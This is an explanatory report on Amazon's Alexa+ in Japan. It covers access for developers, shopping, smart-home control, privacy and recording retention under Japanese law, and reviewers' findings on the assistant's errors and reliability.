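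Smaller Japanese companies will probably have to wait to build for Alexa+, because Amazon works only with selected partners for now. With the original Alexa, even a hobbyist could publish a skill. Language was also a barrier in July 2026, when Amazon's *Alexa+ Developer Docs Home* appeared in English on the Japanese developer site, with an apology and a promise of translations.

People who rely on an old skill, such as a Japanese one for a local bus timetable, also have reason to be careful about switching, because it might not work with Alexa+. In 2025, Yoshitake promised that every skill would remain available on original Alexa, but developers had to ask Amazon to consider theirs for Alexa+.

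### Shopping on Amazon

When Alexa+ launched in Japan, it could help with purchases only from Amazon's own shop. Before Maruyama chose her rainwear on stage, Alexa+ listed what she would need to climb a mountain, including boots, a compass, a water bottle and snacks.

Alexa+ only added to the cart in this case, but Amazon says it can also suggest a present and order it. Visconti said that as New Year approaches, Alexa+ could explain the meaning of each dish in *osechi* (the traditional holiday food), suggest recipes and help order it.

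Choosing by voice alone is harder than choosing on a screen. Asking for "the second one", as Maruyama did, works well if the customer can see the products on an Echo Show. On a speaker without a display, the customer has to remember what Alexa+ said about each jacket, and would probably want to check sizes and photographs on a phone before paying.

On 12 November, Amazon renamed Rufus, the shopping chatbot on its website and shopping app, "Alexa for Shopping", as described in CoRRiENTE's *Amazon、AIショッピングアシスタント「Rufus」を「Alexa for Shopping」に刷新* (2026). The chatbot is separate from early access to Alexa+ and is free for anybody with an Amazon account, without Prime, an invitation or an Echo.

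A shopper can give a child's age, a budget and a delivery date, and the chatbot will suggest birthday presents that fit. It can compare two pairs of earphones by features, price and reviews, or write a buying guide for a more complicated product such as a television. It can also add a customer's usual coffee or pet food to the cart.

The price history may be the most useful function for cautious shoppers. It shows how a product's price has changed over the past 30 or 90 days, which makes it easier to judge whether a "sale" is a real reduction.

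Amazon wants the shopping chatbot and the home assistant to share customer information across devices. The shopping version already uses details about a customer's family members, pets, interests and diet. Customers can ask to see this information and can correct or delete it.

Amazon did not say in its English launch announcement whether companies can pay for a place in these recommendations in Japan. It sells advertising in its ordinary search results and marks the paid entries as sponsored. Shoppers can see that label on a screen and scroll past it, but through a speaker they may hear only two or three suggestions, and they would know that a seller had paid only if Alexa+ told them.

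Alexa+ will also have to choose between outside services. Amazon tells companies that Alexa+ can suggest them to customers who have never heard of them. Once Uber Eats and Demae-can both work with Alexa+, a customer who asks for curry without naming a service could get it from either. The choice is easy if the customer has linked only one of them. Amazon hasn't explained how Alexa+ will choose if both are linked, or whether payment could influence the choice.

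### Controlling a home

Home control was much further along than restaurant bookings when early access began, partly because Amazon rebuilt the assistant but kept the connections that appliance makers already used. A lamp that worked with the original Alexa should therefore work with Alexa+ without any effort from its maker.

Japan has over 50 million households, so the more than 15 million connected devices that Visconti mentioned are roughly one for every four households. The share of households that have any is probably much smaller, since people who buy one smart lamp often buy more.

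#### Several appliances at once

One tester in Amazon's video liked being able to say, in effect, "Alexa, turn down the air conditioner. Oh, and turn on the fan." He felt this was closer to a conversation because he did not have to pause between the two instructions.

The sentence contains two tasks, perhaps for products from different companies. Alexa+ has to separate them and send each instruction to the right appliance. It also has to decide what "down" means. The tester presumably wanted a lower temperature in summer, but he didn't say by how many degrees.

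#### Routines created by speaking

A routine (定型アクション in Japanese) is a saved list of actions that Alexa carries out together. The original Alexa had routines, but people had to set them up in the app. With Alexa+, they can create or change a routine by describing it aloud.

Alexa+ can also propose a routine. When Maruyama said she wanted to get up early, it offered to brighten the bedroom lights gradually, switch on the living-room air conditioner and play music. The "tidy up" command that CoRRiENTE saw was also a routine.

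Routines may be a good compromise for people who find a conversational assistant unpredictable. When a user creates a routine, the language model interprets their description, and they can check the result. After that, the same short command should start the same actions every time.

#### Remarks instead of commands

With Alexa+, people don't always have to say what they want an appliance to do. Amazon's examples for Japan include "It's dark", which turns on the lights in the room where the speaker is, and "I'm a bit cold", which adjusts the heating. At the event, somebody asked for lighting to match the evening's mood, and Alexa+ turned the lamps pumpkin orange for Halloween.

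"I'm cold" in January is a reason to turn up the heating, but in August it more likely means that the air conditioning is too strong. To respond correctly, Alexa+ needs to identify which room the person is talking about and which mode the appliance is in. The remark alone also doesn't show whether other people in the room are comfortable.

Such remarks work only when Alexa+ is listening. A person normally has to say "Alexa" first, so complaining about the cold to a spouse should not affect the heating. It might do so shortly after another request, when Alexa+ may still be listening for a follow-up. A wrong guess then would be annoying, but easy to correct for lights and temperatures.

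#### Which appliances work

Customers need Alexa-compatible appliances and have to connect them first. Amazon named SwitchBot, which makes small home automation devices, and Panasonic among the supported brands. Some products from these brands may not be compatible, so buyers may want to check the model.

Since 2022, Alexa has also supported Matter, an industry standard that lets appliances from different brands work with the same assistant. An ordinary lamp or plug with a Matter logo on the box will therefore probably work with Alexa, although some functions may not work by voice.

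Many air conditioners in Japanese homes have no internet connection, only an infrared remote control. Amazon recommends controlling these with a smart remote, a small box that connects to Wi-Fi and sends the same infrared signals. It is a cheap way to let Alexa+ adjust an old air conditioner when someone says "I'm cold".

Infrared signals normally go only one way, so the smart remote can send the air conditioner a command to heat the room but gets no confirmation that it arrived. If furniture blocks the signal, Alexa+ may report success while the room stays cold. Its record of the current setting may also be wrong if somebody has used the original remote.

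Alexa can control only basic functions on most smart appliances, such as switching them on or choosing a temperature. The Smart Home AI Toolkit, which Amazon also announced in Japan, is meant to give it access to more. A manufacturer can upload a product's documentation or describe its functions in ordinary language, and the toolkit produces most of the connection to Alexa+ within hours, according to Amazon.

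In *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful*, Mehrotra describes a washing machine with 30 programmes. A parent tells Alexa+ that a football shirt needs a thorough wash in cold water, and it picks the right programme. The toolkit's first brands included Bosch, Whirlpool, iRobot and Eufy, but it was still in preview, and the article does not cover Japan. The toolkit would be more useful there if Japanese manufacturers adopted it for their washing machines and rice cookers.

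Amazon also said, either to Digital Trends or in an announcement at the time, that smart home "engagement" rises by nearly 50% in the first month after customers upgrade to Alexa+.

### What Google and Apple offer

Google and Apple have sold smart speakers in Japan for years, and people can use them to control compatible appliances in Japanese, so being able to turn on a lamp by voice is no reason to choose Amazon. Amazon's advantage would have to come from understanding more loosely worded requests and carrying out tasks through other companies' services.

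Google moved faster on restaurants. On 6 November 2026, nine days after Maruyama's demonstration, it launched a restaurant feature in Japan in AI Mode, the chatbot-like part of its search engine. HelenTech's *Google 検索の AI モード、日本でもレストランの予約検索機能を提供開始。ぐるなび、一休、ebica と連携* (2026) lists Google's partners as the restaurant guide Gurunavi, the booking site Ikyu and the reservation system ebica.

A user describes the occasion, such as dinner with friends, and gives the number of people, time, area and type of food. Google then searches several booking sites and checks which restaurants have free tables at that moment (石井, 2026, *AI モード「レストランの予約検索機能」日本解禁*). It lists only places that the user can still book.

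This is a search feature for phones and computers, so it doesn't replace a voice assistant in the kitchen. Visconti's complaint that most AI requires people to take out a phone applies to it. But in November a person in Japan could use Google to find an available table for that evening, while Alexa+ users were still waiting for Tabelog.

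## What it remembers, and who controls the recordings

Alexa+ can't suggest a dinner that everyone will like without information about the people eating. Amazon stores users' past conversations, appointments, uploaded documents and photos, facts they ask Alexa+ to remember, and preferences it infers from their requests. It also keeps recordings of what people say to Alexa+ unless they change a setting.

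Amazon describes its privacy controls only briefly in its announcement for Japan, but in much more detail on its American help pages. Most of the system is probably the same in Japan, though storage periods and legal terms could differ. Customers in Japan can check the Alexa app to see which controls are available to them.

### How a remembered fact changes an answer

At the Tokyo event, Mai Maruyama told Alexa+ that Kaoru and Tsubasa were coming over that evening and asked for dinner ideas. Alexa+ suggested *shōgayaki*, pork fried with ginger, because Kaoru liked comforting home cooking and Tsubasa loved meat. Maruyama hadn't mentioned either preference in her question, so Alexa+ was using information it already had.

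Amazon hasn't published the exact steps, but they are probably similar to the way the system uses a list of lamps or speakers. Software adds what it has stored about the two guests to the prompt, and the language model then finds a dish that suits both. The model doesn't change. If Maruyama deleted the fact about Tsubasa, it would be missing from the next prompt and Alexa+ might suggest grilled fish instead.

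Amazon says Alexa+ learns preferences in two ways. Users can tell it to remember something, such as a favourite musician or a disliked food. It also looks for patterns in their requests and occasionally asks them to confirm what it has inferred. In Tokyo, Gianmaria Visconti gave the example of a user who is cutting down on carbohydrates and later gets low-carb suggestions. One of the Japanese testers in *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* asked for a recipe with chicken, aubergine, green peppers and tinned tomatoes, and was impressed that Alexa+ took her tastes into account.

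Inferred preferences are easier to get wrong than stated ones. If a grandchild visits for a week and keeps asking for cartoon songs, Alexa+ might conclude that the grandparents like them. Stated facts can also go out of date, for example if Tsubasa stops eating meat. A badly chosen song does no harm, but a mistake about a guest's allergy could, so it is still safer to check the ingredients when cooking for them.

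### How Alexa+ tells family members apart

Amazon says that Alexa+ recognizes family members and learns their individual tastes. It can recognize them by voice with a feature called voice ID, which compares their requests with a voice sample they provided earlier. In the school handout demonstration, Alexa+ used voice recognition to choose which email account to use when writing to the school.

Recognizing a voice is always somewhat uncertain, because two sisters may sound alike and a cold can change somebody's voice. Amazon hasn't published error rates for Japanese households.

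Voice ID also depends on stored recordings. If a customer chooses not to save any, Amazon deletes every voice ID on the account and the feature stops working, according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*. Automatic deletion after a few months can have the same effect, because it may remove the recordings Alexa used to learn the voice. A family that stops saving recordings for privacy therefore makes it harder for Alexa+ to tell whose calendar to read aloud.

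### From the microphone to Amazon's servers

An Echo listens for its wake word by comparing sounds with a stored acoustic pattern. Normally it sends nothing to Amazon until it detects a match or somebody presses the button that activates Alexa. The recording it sends starts a fraction of a second before the wake word and continues until the system determines that the exchange is over. A blue light shows that the device is recording. Users can also set the device to play a short tone, which is useful when the Echo is out of sight.

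If the Echo mistakes another word for "Alexa", it sends whatever follows in the same way.

Amazon's British help page, *Alexa, Echo Devices and Your Privacy*, also describes recordings going to the company's servers. The same is probably true in Japan, since the large models that Alexa+ depends on run on those servers.

Amazon turns on a setting called Follow Up Mode for compatible devices when a customer joins Alexa+. After a reply, the Echo accepts another request for a while without the user repeating the wake word "Alexa", and on some devices people can interrupt it. Lights show when it is ready for a follow-up and when it is recording.

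This makes it easier to record something by accident. Suppose a woman asks Alexa+ about tomorrow's weather, then mentions to her husband his hospital appointment. She used the wake word only for the first sentence, but the Echo may still be listening for a follow-up. The audio may reach Amazon before the system determines whether the second sentence was meant for it.

A button on the Echo cuts power to its microphones and turns on a red light. While the microphones are off, the device can't detect the wake word or record anything. This is the surest way to keep a conversation private without unplugging the speaker.

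### How long Amazon keeps recordings

American customers can choose how long Amazon stores their requests:

| Setting | Voice recordings | Transcripts and typed requests |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic deletion | Until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes them |
| Delete after 18 months | 18 months after the last request in a chat | The same |
| Delete after 3 months | 3 months after the last request in a chat | The same |
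| Don't save recordings | Until Amazon has processed the request | 30 days after the last interaction in a chat |

A "chat" is a group of requests that the system classifies as related, and the retention period restarts whenever the user adds to it. If somebody asks about hotels in Kyoto on 1 November and adds to the same chat on 20 November, the three-month setting would keep the whole chat until 20 February.

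The last setting is the strictest for both recordings and transcripts. The device still sends each recording to Amazon, which deletes it afterwards and keeps a transcript for a month.

When users speak to Alexa+ on its American website, Amazon converts the speech to text, automatically deletes the audio and lets them check the text before sending it. The Japanese site, alexa.jp, probably works the same way.

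### What customers can see and delete

The privacy dashboard, in the Alexa app and online, lets customers play Alexa's recordings, read the transcripts and delete either. They can also delete information Alexa has received from other companies' smart home devices. Uploaded files have their own page, where customers can filter them by date, family profile or file type and view, download or delete each one, according to Amazon's *Review or Delete Attachments Uploaded to Alexa+*.

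Facts that a user has asked Alexa+ to remember are in another part of the privacy menu, called "Remember This". *Manage Remember This with Alexa+*, a British help page from Amazon, explains "archiving" these notes. Archiving usually hides something rather than erasing it, so a person who wants a note permanently deleted may need to do more.

With the original Alexa, people who have enabled the option can say "Delete everything I said today". This doesn't work with Alexa+, according to Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History*. Alexa+ users have to use the app or website instead, which is inconvenient for people who chose a speaker because they find screens difficult.

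Deleting a recording doesn't delete everything that came from it. If a user says "Remind me to call the clinic on Friday" and then deletes the recording and transcript, the reminder stays. Amazon may also keep uploaded files, preferences, shopping searches and records of what Alexa did. Some of this is necessary, since few people would want to lose their alarms when they clear their history. But to remove the clinic from Alexa+, the user would also have to delete the reminder, and perhaps a saved fact or a calendar entry.

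If a user reports a problem with a conversation, Amazon also keeps a copy of its text. Developers of outside skills never receive the voice recordings, but they may keep other information from a request, which Amazon can't delete. Amazon can take some time to delete the data it holds itself, and Alexa may continue to use that data in its answers until then.

Amazon stores Alexa history separately for each national store, so a customer who has moved to Japan and switched an American account to the Japanese store must delete the recordings in both.

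### Who listens, and what Amazon trains with the recordings

Amazon uses customers' requests to train its AI models, and employs people to review what it calls "an extremely small sample" of them. A reviewer might notice, for example, that Alexa heard "Boston" when the customer said "Austin", or judge whether an answer about the news was accurate. Amazon argues that it needs real requests because accents, dialects, vocabulary and background noise vary among customers. That argument is reasonable for Japanese, given its pitch accents and dialects.

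Amazon hasn't published the share of recordings that reviewers check, but even an extremely small share can be a lot. With about 10 billion interactions a year in Japan, checking one in 100,000 would mean reviewing about 100,000 a year from there alone.

American customers can control whether Amazon uses their voice recordings to improve its services. Amazon says separately that it keeps transcripts and typed requests partly for the same purpose, so opting out may not stop it from using the text of a customer's requests.

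Opting out or deleting requests later also can't undo earlier training. Amazon may keep using a model trained on somebody's requests after deleting the requests. This is a common limitation of machine learning, because training spreads each example's influence across a model's parameters and there is no single entry to remove. Amazon may also keep copies of the requests that it has separated from the person's account.

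### The local option that Amazon withdrew in 2025

Some Echo owners could once stop their recordings from leaving the device. A setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" made the Echo turn speech into text itself and send Amazon only the text. The setting was available on the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15, and only to customers in the United States who used Alexa in English.

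On 28 March 2025, as Alexa+ was about to reach its first American customers, Amazon ended the setting that kept voice recordings out of its cloud. The company told users by email that its new generative AI features relied on the cloud's processing power. It replaced the setting with an option to have recordings deleted after processing, according to Startup Daily's *Amazon’s going to send your Alexa conversations to its cloud*. Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* reported that the change also applied to people who stayed with the original Alexa.

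Critics saw this as the loss of one of the few ways to protect recordings from Amazon. Gizmodo's *Amazon Will Listen to All Your Voice Recordings If You Use Alexa+* concluded that people who wanted to keep their voices from the company might have to give up Alexa. heise online's *Amazon Alexa* argued that Amazon was at least accepting weaker privacy for its new assistant.

Gizmodo's headline is an exaggeration if "listen" refers to people, since reviewers hear only a sample. The old setting also gave less protection than its name might suggest, because Amazon still received the text of every request. But a voice recording can also reveal a person's approximate age, their mood, and who else is in the room.

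Amazon's technical reason is only partly convincing. Umar Iqbal, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, agreed in a university news article that Echo devices aren't powerful enough to run large AI models, but said more privacy-friendly designs exist, citing Apple as more selective about what it sends to the cloud. Amazon's earlier setting supports his point, because an Echo could still turn speech into text and leave the rest to a large model on Amazon's servers, although Alexa+ might then lose information from the speaker's tone of voice.

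Customers in Japan never had the option, so they lost nothing in 2025. The decision affects them mainly by making a Japanese version much less likely.

### Guests, children and shared accounts

Kaoru and Tsubasa may never have agreed to let Amazon store their tastes in food. Their host could have given Alexa that information in one sentence while they weren't there. Under Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* for the United States, the account holder accepts the terms for everyone who uses Alexa under the account. Amazon's American device terms extend this to household members and others who use the device (Amazon, 2024). A guest who asks an Echo to play a song has probably never read the terms that the host accepted for them.

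A host can tell guests about the speaker or turn off its microphones. Telling them matters more with Alexa+, because guests who know that an Echo responds to "Alexa" may not expect it to respond to a sentence without that word.

Family members can also learn things about each other from Alexa+. In Tokyo, Maruyama asked about weekends in July and Alexa+ read out two that were free. That is harmless, but it would be a problem if Alexa+ read out an appointment with a divorce lawyer or told someone when their birthday present would arrive. Voice ID may help Alexa+ choose the right calendar, but it can't prevent other people in the room from hearing the answer.

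The privacy dashboard can also expose users' private requests to their families, because it shows the recordings and requests associated with an Amazon account, which several people often share. A parent checking what Amazon has stored may come across a teenager's questions about sex or depression. A controlling partner could use the same page to monitor someone. Short storage periods limit what family members can see, as well as what Amazon keeps.

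Children can't be expected to judge any of this themselves. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay 25 million dollars in civil penalties in the United States after authorities there accused it of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely. Parents in Japan who want to limit what Amazon keeps could start with the deletion settings and check the page of uploaded files for school documents the family no longer needs.

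### What the Echo Time measures at night

The Echo Time's ultrasonic sensor detects a sleeper's breathing from the nightstand, according to Matta's *Amazon Echo Time für 214,99 Euro*. Such sensors send out sound too high for people to hear and measure the echoes, which change slightly as the sleeper's chest rises and falls.

The clock uses these measurements to estimate how deeply the person is sleeping. Its smart alarm looks for a moment of lighter sleep within 10 to 60 minutes of the set time, according to *Amazon's Echo Time is a $200 camera-free smart clock* (Steele, 2026), so an alarm set for 7:00 might go off at 6:40. A children's version has sleep schedules that parents control.

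In *Amazon Echo Time im Test*, a German review, Hüber found that the clock used data about his breathing and sleep phases only in the background and gave him no access to them. Owners therefore can't check whether the measurements are right or see what the device has recorded about them, though a sleep tracker without charts may suit people who worry about their sleep.

Amazon did not explain in its English launch announcement whether breathing data leaves the clock, how long it is kept or whether the company uses it for anything besides the alarm. This matters because a record of someone's nights can show when they are away, when they sleep badly and possibly when they are ill. If two people share a bed, the sensor might also pick up the breathing of someone who never agreed to be monitored.

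On Echo devices with presence detection, turning off the microphones also turns off presence detection. Turning them off may well stop the Echo Time's sleep monitor too, but the owner would then be unable to speak to the clock.

### What Japanese law requires

Japan's main privacy law is the Act on the Protection of Personal Information. It applies to foreign companies that offer products or services to people in Japan, so Amazon has to follow it even if an American part of the company handles the recordings. It doesn't apply to private individuals at home, so it doesn't stop a husband from reading his wife's requests in the dashboard.

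In Japan, companies generally don't need consent to collect ordinary personal information. They have to specify and disclose what they will use it for, keep it secure and get consent before using it for anything else. Amazon can therefore train models on requests from Japan without asking about each one, if its announced purposes cover training. Data that lets a computer identify someone by voice counts as personal information in itself, so a voice ID should count too.

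The rules are stricter for sensitive information such as medical history, which a company normally needs the person's consent to obtain. If a woman tells Alexa+ about her father's diabetes, the consent would in principle have to come from her father. Breathing data from a bedside clock probably doesn't count as sensitive, because the regulator's guidelines exclude ordinary body measurements obtained without any connection to medical care or a health check.

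Under Japanese law, a company generally needs a person's consent to pass their personal data to another company abroad. It must first tell the person which country the data will go to, how that country protects personal information and what the recipient does to protect it. These requirements don't apply to transfers to countries whose protection Japan recognizes as equivalent, such as those in the European Union, or to recipients that maintain safeguards matching those in Japanese law. The United States isn't one of the recognized countries.

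Whether the transfer rules apply to Alexa+ depends on which Amazon company collects the recordings and where it stores them. They would apply if Amazon's Japanese company collected the recordings and sent them to its American parent. If the American company collected them directly from customers, there might be no transfer in the legal sense, but the Act's other requirements would still apply.

People can ask a company to show them the personal data it holds about them and to correct mistakes. They can also demand that the company delete the data or stop using it in some circumstances, such as when the company no longer needs it. An Echo Time owner could ask to see the breathing data that the clock doesn't display, if Amazon stores it in a form linked to the owner.

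The Act sets no age at which children can consent for themselves. In its guidance, the regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, suggests that parents or guardians should generally consent for children up to an age somewhere between 12 and 15. In January 2026, the commission published a plan to amend the Act. The proposals include a clear rule that companies must deal with the parents or guardians of children under 16, and financial penalties for serious violations.

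The plan would also let companies produce statistics from personal data without consent, including for some AI development. This might make it easier to train a speech model on many people's recordings. The change wouldn't cover a memory such as Tsubasa's love of meat, which is useful to Alexa+ only because it is about one person. Earlier amendments took effect about one to two years after the Diet passed them, so the existing rules very likely still applied when Alexa+ launched in October.

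## How well it works: trials, reviews and complaints

By early December 2026, customers in Japan had been able to use Alexa+ for just over five weeks, and nearly all the public evidence of how well it works there came from Amazon. Reviewers in the United States and Europe have used the service for longer, so their experience is the best available guide for Japan, except on the quality of Alexa+'s Japanese.

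### What Amazon's Japanese testers reported

Amazon's video at the Tokyo event had short remarks from five members of its Japanese test group, according to *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！*. All five liked Alexa+. One man asked for the air conditioner and the fan in a single request, and a woman got a recipe that suited her tastes. Another man, who had forgotten a film's title, found it by naming the lead actor and describing the film vaguely. Another woman said that Alexa+ entered a school trip in her calendar using only a picture of the schedule. The only criticism was of odd intonation, and the tester who mentioned it had noticed an improvement.

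The remarks suggest that Alexa+ can do these things in Japanese at least some of the time. They don't show how often it fails, because Amazon chose which testers and sentences to quote. If there were 200 testers and only 20 were happy, Amazon could still have quoted only happy ones. The man who found a film didn't say how many attempts he needed or whether he failed to find others.

One exchange on stage went less smoothly than the rest. Mai Maruyama asked Alexa+ to tell her when it was time to cook the pork, and it answered that it would set a timer. In the transcript, it doesn't ask how long the timer should run or mention a time, though the transcript may have left something out.

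Japanese outlets have covered the price, the new devices and the demonstrations, but none seems to have published a review yet based on using Alexa+ at home for a week or more.

### What reviewers abroad liked

One of the most detailed reviews is *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed* from Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products. The reviewer, Dan Wroclawski, has more than 70 connected devices at home. He got access to Alexa+ in October 2025 and used it mainly on a four-year-old Echo Show 15, which has a large screen.

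Wroclawski no longer had to remember what he had named each lamp. He could say "the light over the sink" and Alexa+ turned on the right one. When he remarked that the bathroom was damp, it started the extractor fan. He asked for the garden lights to come on if a camera detected movement in the middle of the night, and Alexa+ set up a routine that ran between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. It also added an event to his calendar for the first and third Tuesday of every month.

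The original Alexa often failed to understand his five-year-old son, who says "um", pauses and repeats words, but Alexa+ understood almost everything the boy asked. BGR's *4 Reasons Why Alexa+ Is Actually Worth Paying For In 2026* (2026) also lists understanding children as a strength of Alexa+. This supports Gianmaria Visconti's argument that speech suits the whole household, although only for English so far.

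Other reviewers were also positive overall, with reservations. TechRadar's *I've spent a week with Alexa+ early access* described a steady mix of pleasant surprises and frustrating bugs on a 15-inch Echo Show in 2025. Tom's Guide's *I’ve been using Alexa+ for 3 months* praised its conversation and use of the screen, but called the tasks it should complete by itself "half-baked". In the United Kingdom, T3's *I’ve been using Alexa+ for two weeks* found it hard not to be impressed.

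Fortune (2025) tried Alexa+ on an eight-inch Echo Show in July 2025 and thought it far better at conversation than the original Alexa. But several times the reviewer had to say "Alexa" again after pausing mid-conversation, because the device had stopped listening. This could be a bigger problem in Japanese, where the verb normally comes last. Someone who hesitates after "Ribingu no denki o…" ("The living-room light…") hasn't yet said whether to turn it on or off.

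### Trouble with lamps, fans and music

In September 2025, Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, who reviews smart home products for The Verge, reported on several months of using Alexa+. Siegler's *Grading Alexa+ on a Curve* quotes much of her review. She liked planning routines with Alexa+, which built, adjusted and tested them within minutes. It also helped her set up an air purifier.

Some requests took up to 15 seconds. Lights and the thermostat responded fast enough, but she sometimes waited more than ten seconds for the weather or a song. Worse, "Turn on the bathroom fan for 15 minutes," a command she had used for years, stopped working. Sometimes Alexa+ told her it had to create a routine and then didn't run it, and sometimes it turned the fan on and never turned it off. She tried about a dozen times without getting a consistent result.

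Siegler had read perhaps a dozen reviews by then, and objected that they called Alexa+ an upgrade while describing a downgrade. His objection fits Tuohy's fan but not Wroclawski's review, which came out later. Wroclawski had spent about two years moving his smart home away from Alexa, and Alexa+ persuaded him to pause.

In December 2025, some users complained that Alexa+ took four to five seconds to respond to basic commands such as turning on lights, whereas they remembered the original Alexa as instant (PiunikaWeb, 2025). Amazon had just begun to upgrade American Prime members automatically, so many people comparing the two assistants had not asked for the new one. TechRepublic's *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning* reported that some users thought Alexa+ more capable, but others experienced delays and trouble with requests as simple as playing Christmas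 songs. Many were angrier about the automatic upgrade itself, because they could return to the original Alexa only afterwards. Customers in Japan currently join by invitation or by buying a device, so they are less likely to be surprised by the change.

Similar complaints continued after Alexa+ left early access in the United States. Trock (2026), in *4 Of The Weirdest Alexa Habits Users Have Encountered*, describes a Reddit user who every morning had to repeat the command to turn off the house lights. Another had ten smart plugs at home, but Alexa+ said it couldn't find any. BGR's article also mentions reminders with the wrong date or time and bedroom lights that came on instead of living-room lights. It recommends checking every new reminder in the app, which makes setting one by voice much less convenient.

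In Europe, *Alexa+ alla prova* (Moauro, 2026) called speed the weak point of the Italian version, especially when a request needs more reasoning. The harshest recent review comes from Germany, in mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (5 November 2026). Martin Thalberg, a longtime Alexa user with several Echo devices, got access by buying a new device and gave up after a week. Lamps seemed very slow to respond, and Alexa+ confused rooms and device groups or didn't recognize them at all. When he named a lamp and a brightness, it tried to turn up the heating.

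Thalberg's article is an opinion piece, and he didn't time the lamps or count the mistakes. Still, it appeared a week after the Japanese launch and six months after the German one, so it is better evidence of the current service than most American reviews.

### Wrong facts and overheard conversations

In *Alexa+, the Liar?*, a June 2026 test for Notebookcheck, Bernhard Rotter asked Alexa+ about Lake Neufeld in Austria. Alexa+ told him the lake was only a few metres deep. It is 24 metres deep, and Rotter became suspicious only because he knew people dive there. He thinks Alexa+ confused it with Lake Neusiedl, a much shallower lake with a similar name. When he asked the same question in the app's chat, he got the right answer every time.

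Alexa+ gave Wroclawski the wrong day for a snowstorm. When he ordered an Uber, it had the wrong addresses for both his home and his destination, although it gave his home address correctly when he asked. A user in Trock's article asked for the address of the local post office and got that of a law firm in the next town.

Alexa+ will have many chances to make the same kind of mistake with place names in Japan. For instance, Tokyo and Hiroshima each have a city called Fuchū, written and pronounced the same way. Someone who asks about the post office in Fuchū would notice an address 600 kilometres away, but might not notice opening hours for the wrong branch.

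Other errors are easier to spot. Rotter asked for a vegetarian moussaka recipe, and Alexa+ read the dash in front of each ingredient as "minus", telling him he needed "minus 500 grams of potatoes".

Follow Up Mode caused a more troublesome mistake. Rotter set a timer while cooking and kept talking with his parents. A few minutes later, Alexa+ said something that nobody caught. He then found that it had deleted the timer, apparently because it had mistaken part of the conversation for an instruction. This could happen just as easily in Japan, and people may prefer to turn the mode off while cooking.

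### How long the faults have lasted

Some faults disappeared within weeks. Uploading pictures didn't work when Wroclawski began his test, but it did by the time he wrote his review. Alexa+ also didn't recognize the motorized curtain in his kitchen for weeks, then suddenly did. The table shows other faults that came up more than once.

| Fault | Earlier report | Later report |
|---|---|---|
| Slow response | The Verge, September 2025 | mobiFlip, November 2026 |
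| Failure to switch something off after a set time | The Verge, September 2025 | Trock, June 2026 |
| Wrong or missing device | Consumer Reports, late 2025 | mobiFlip, November 2026 |
| Wrong address | Consumer Reports, late 2025 | Trock, June 2026 |
| Wrong facts | Consumer Reports, late 2025 | Notebookcheck, June 2026 |

Amazon may have fixed the problem behind an earlier report but still have a different one with the same effect. Trock also doesn't give dates for the Reddit posts, and some could be much older than the article.

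Even so, in both reports about switching something off, Alexa+ seems to have treated a simple delay as a new routine, and the routine failed. Tuohy's Alexa+ said it needed a routine to run the fan for 15 minutes. The user in Trock's article asked it to turn off a light in ten minutes, and it repeatedly created and confirmed a one-time routine but never turned off the light. People in Japan who ask Alexa+ at bedtime to turn off the air conditioner in an hour would be wise to check that it does so the first few times.

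Amazon has responded to complaints about how Alexa+ sounds. TechRadar's *We're definitely beta testing this technology* mentions users who gave up Alexa+ because of its "Valley Girl" way of speaking, missing functions and advertising. By the British launch in March 2026, Amazon had added more voices, and Alexa+ invited new users to change its settings when it introduced itself. In July, BGR still listed overly chatty answers among the complaints.

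Wroclawski was also annoyed that irrelevant advertisements still filled the whole Echo screen. He thought this looked tacky now that Amazon was about to charge for the assistant.

### What Amazon's usage figures measure

Amazon's main evidence that customers like Alexa+ is that they use it more. When it opened the service to all Americans in February 2026, Amazon reported that customers interacted with it "more than twice as much" as with the original Alexa. A month later, the company told Modern Retail (2026) that use was still growing every week, whereas people usually lose interest in a new product. Amazon's Daniel Rausch put the increase at two to three times in TechRadar's *Alexa+ is 'just more delightful,' says Amazon's VP of Alexa and Echo*. According to EMARKETER's *Early Alexa+ use shows agentic voice drives sales*, customers also made three times more purchases.

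Amazon didn't define an "interaction" in these statements, and the count depends on the definition. With the original Alexa, Wroclawski needed three commands for his lights, thermostat and blinds. He can now give all three in one sentence, which may count as a single interaction. But a question about protein powder with six follow-ups could count as seven.

A failed command that someone repeats may also count twice. But repeats can't plausibly explain the whole increase, because half of all attempts would have to fail for repeats alone to double the number of interactions. Customers almost certainly find more to talk to Alexa+ about.

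The figures could still exaggerate the increase if they leave out people who went back to the original Alexa. Suppose ten households each made ten requests a day with the old assistant. With Alexa+, five of them make twenty a day. The other five find it irritating, make six a day and soon switch back. Average use rises by 30% across all ten households, but doubles among the five that stayed. Amazon hasn't explained whether its figures include people who switched back.

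The share of customers who go back would therefore be more informative, but Amazon didn't include it in its February announcement. For the figure to be useful, Amazon would have to state how long after the upgrade it counted, and separate people who asked for Alexa+ from those who got it automatically. PiunikaWeb took the automatic upgrades as a sign that too few people had wanted Alexa+. Amazon said that tens of millions joined early access, but not how many of them chose to, so its statement doesn't refute this.

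There are no comparable figures for Japan yet. Amazon already counts interactions with the original Alexa there, so it could publish a before-and-after comparison.

### Are simple commands less dependable now?

Reviewers broadly agree that Alexa+ is better at conversation and at requests with several parts. They disagree about whether these improvements have made it less dependable at controlling lamps, setting timers and playing music.

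Critics argue that language models are the wrong tool for such tasks. Tangermann's Futurism article on Tuohy's review quotes the objection that nobody designed these models to be predictable, though people want predictability when they control a home. 9to5Mac, summarizing a New York Times review, reports more fluent conversation but also serious reliability problems and missing features. People who use Alexa only for simple things have little to gain that would offset these problems. The columnist in The Star's *Alexa got an AI brain transplant. How smart is it now?* (2025) used five speakers at home for almost nothing but music, timers and the weather forecast, which the speakers handled well before Alexa+.

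When the original Alexa didn't understand Thalberg, it told him so and did nothing. He preferred that to Alexa+ misunderstanding a simple command and acting on it.

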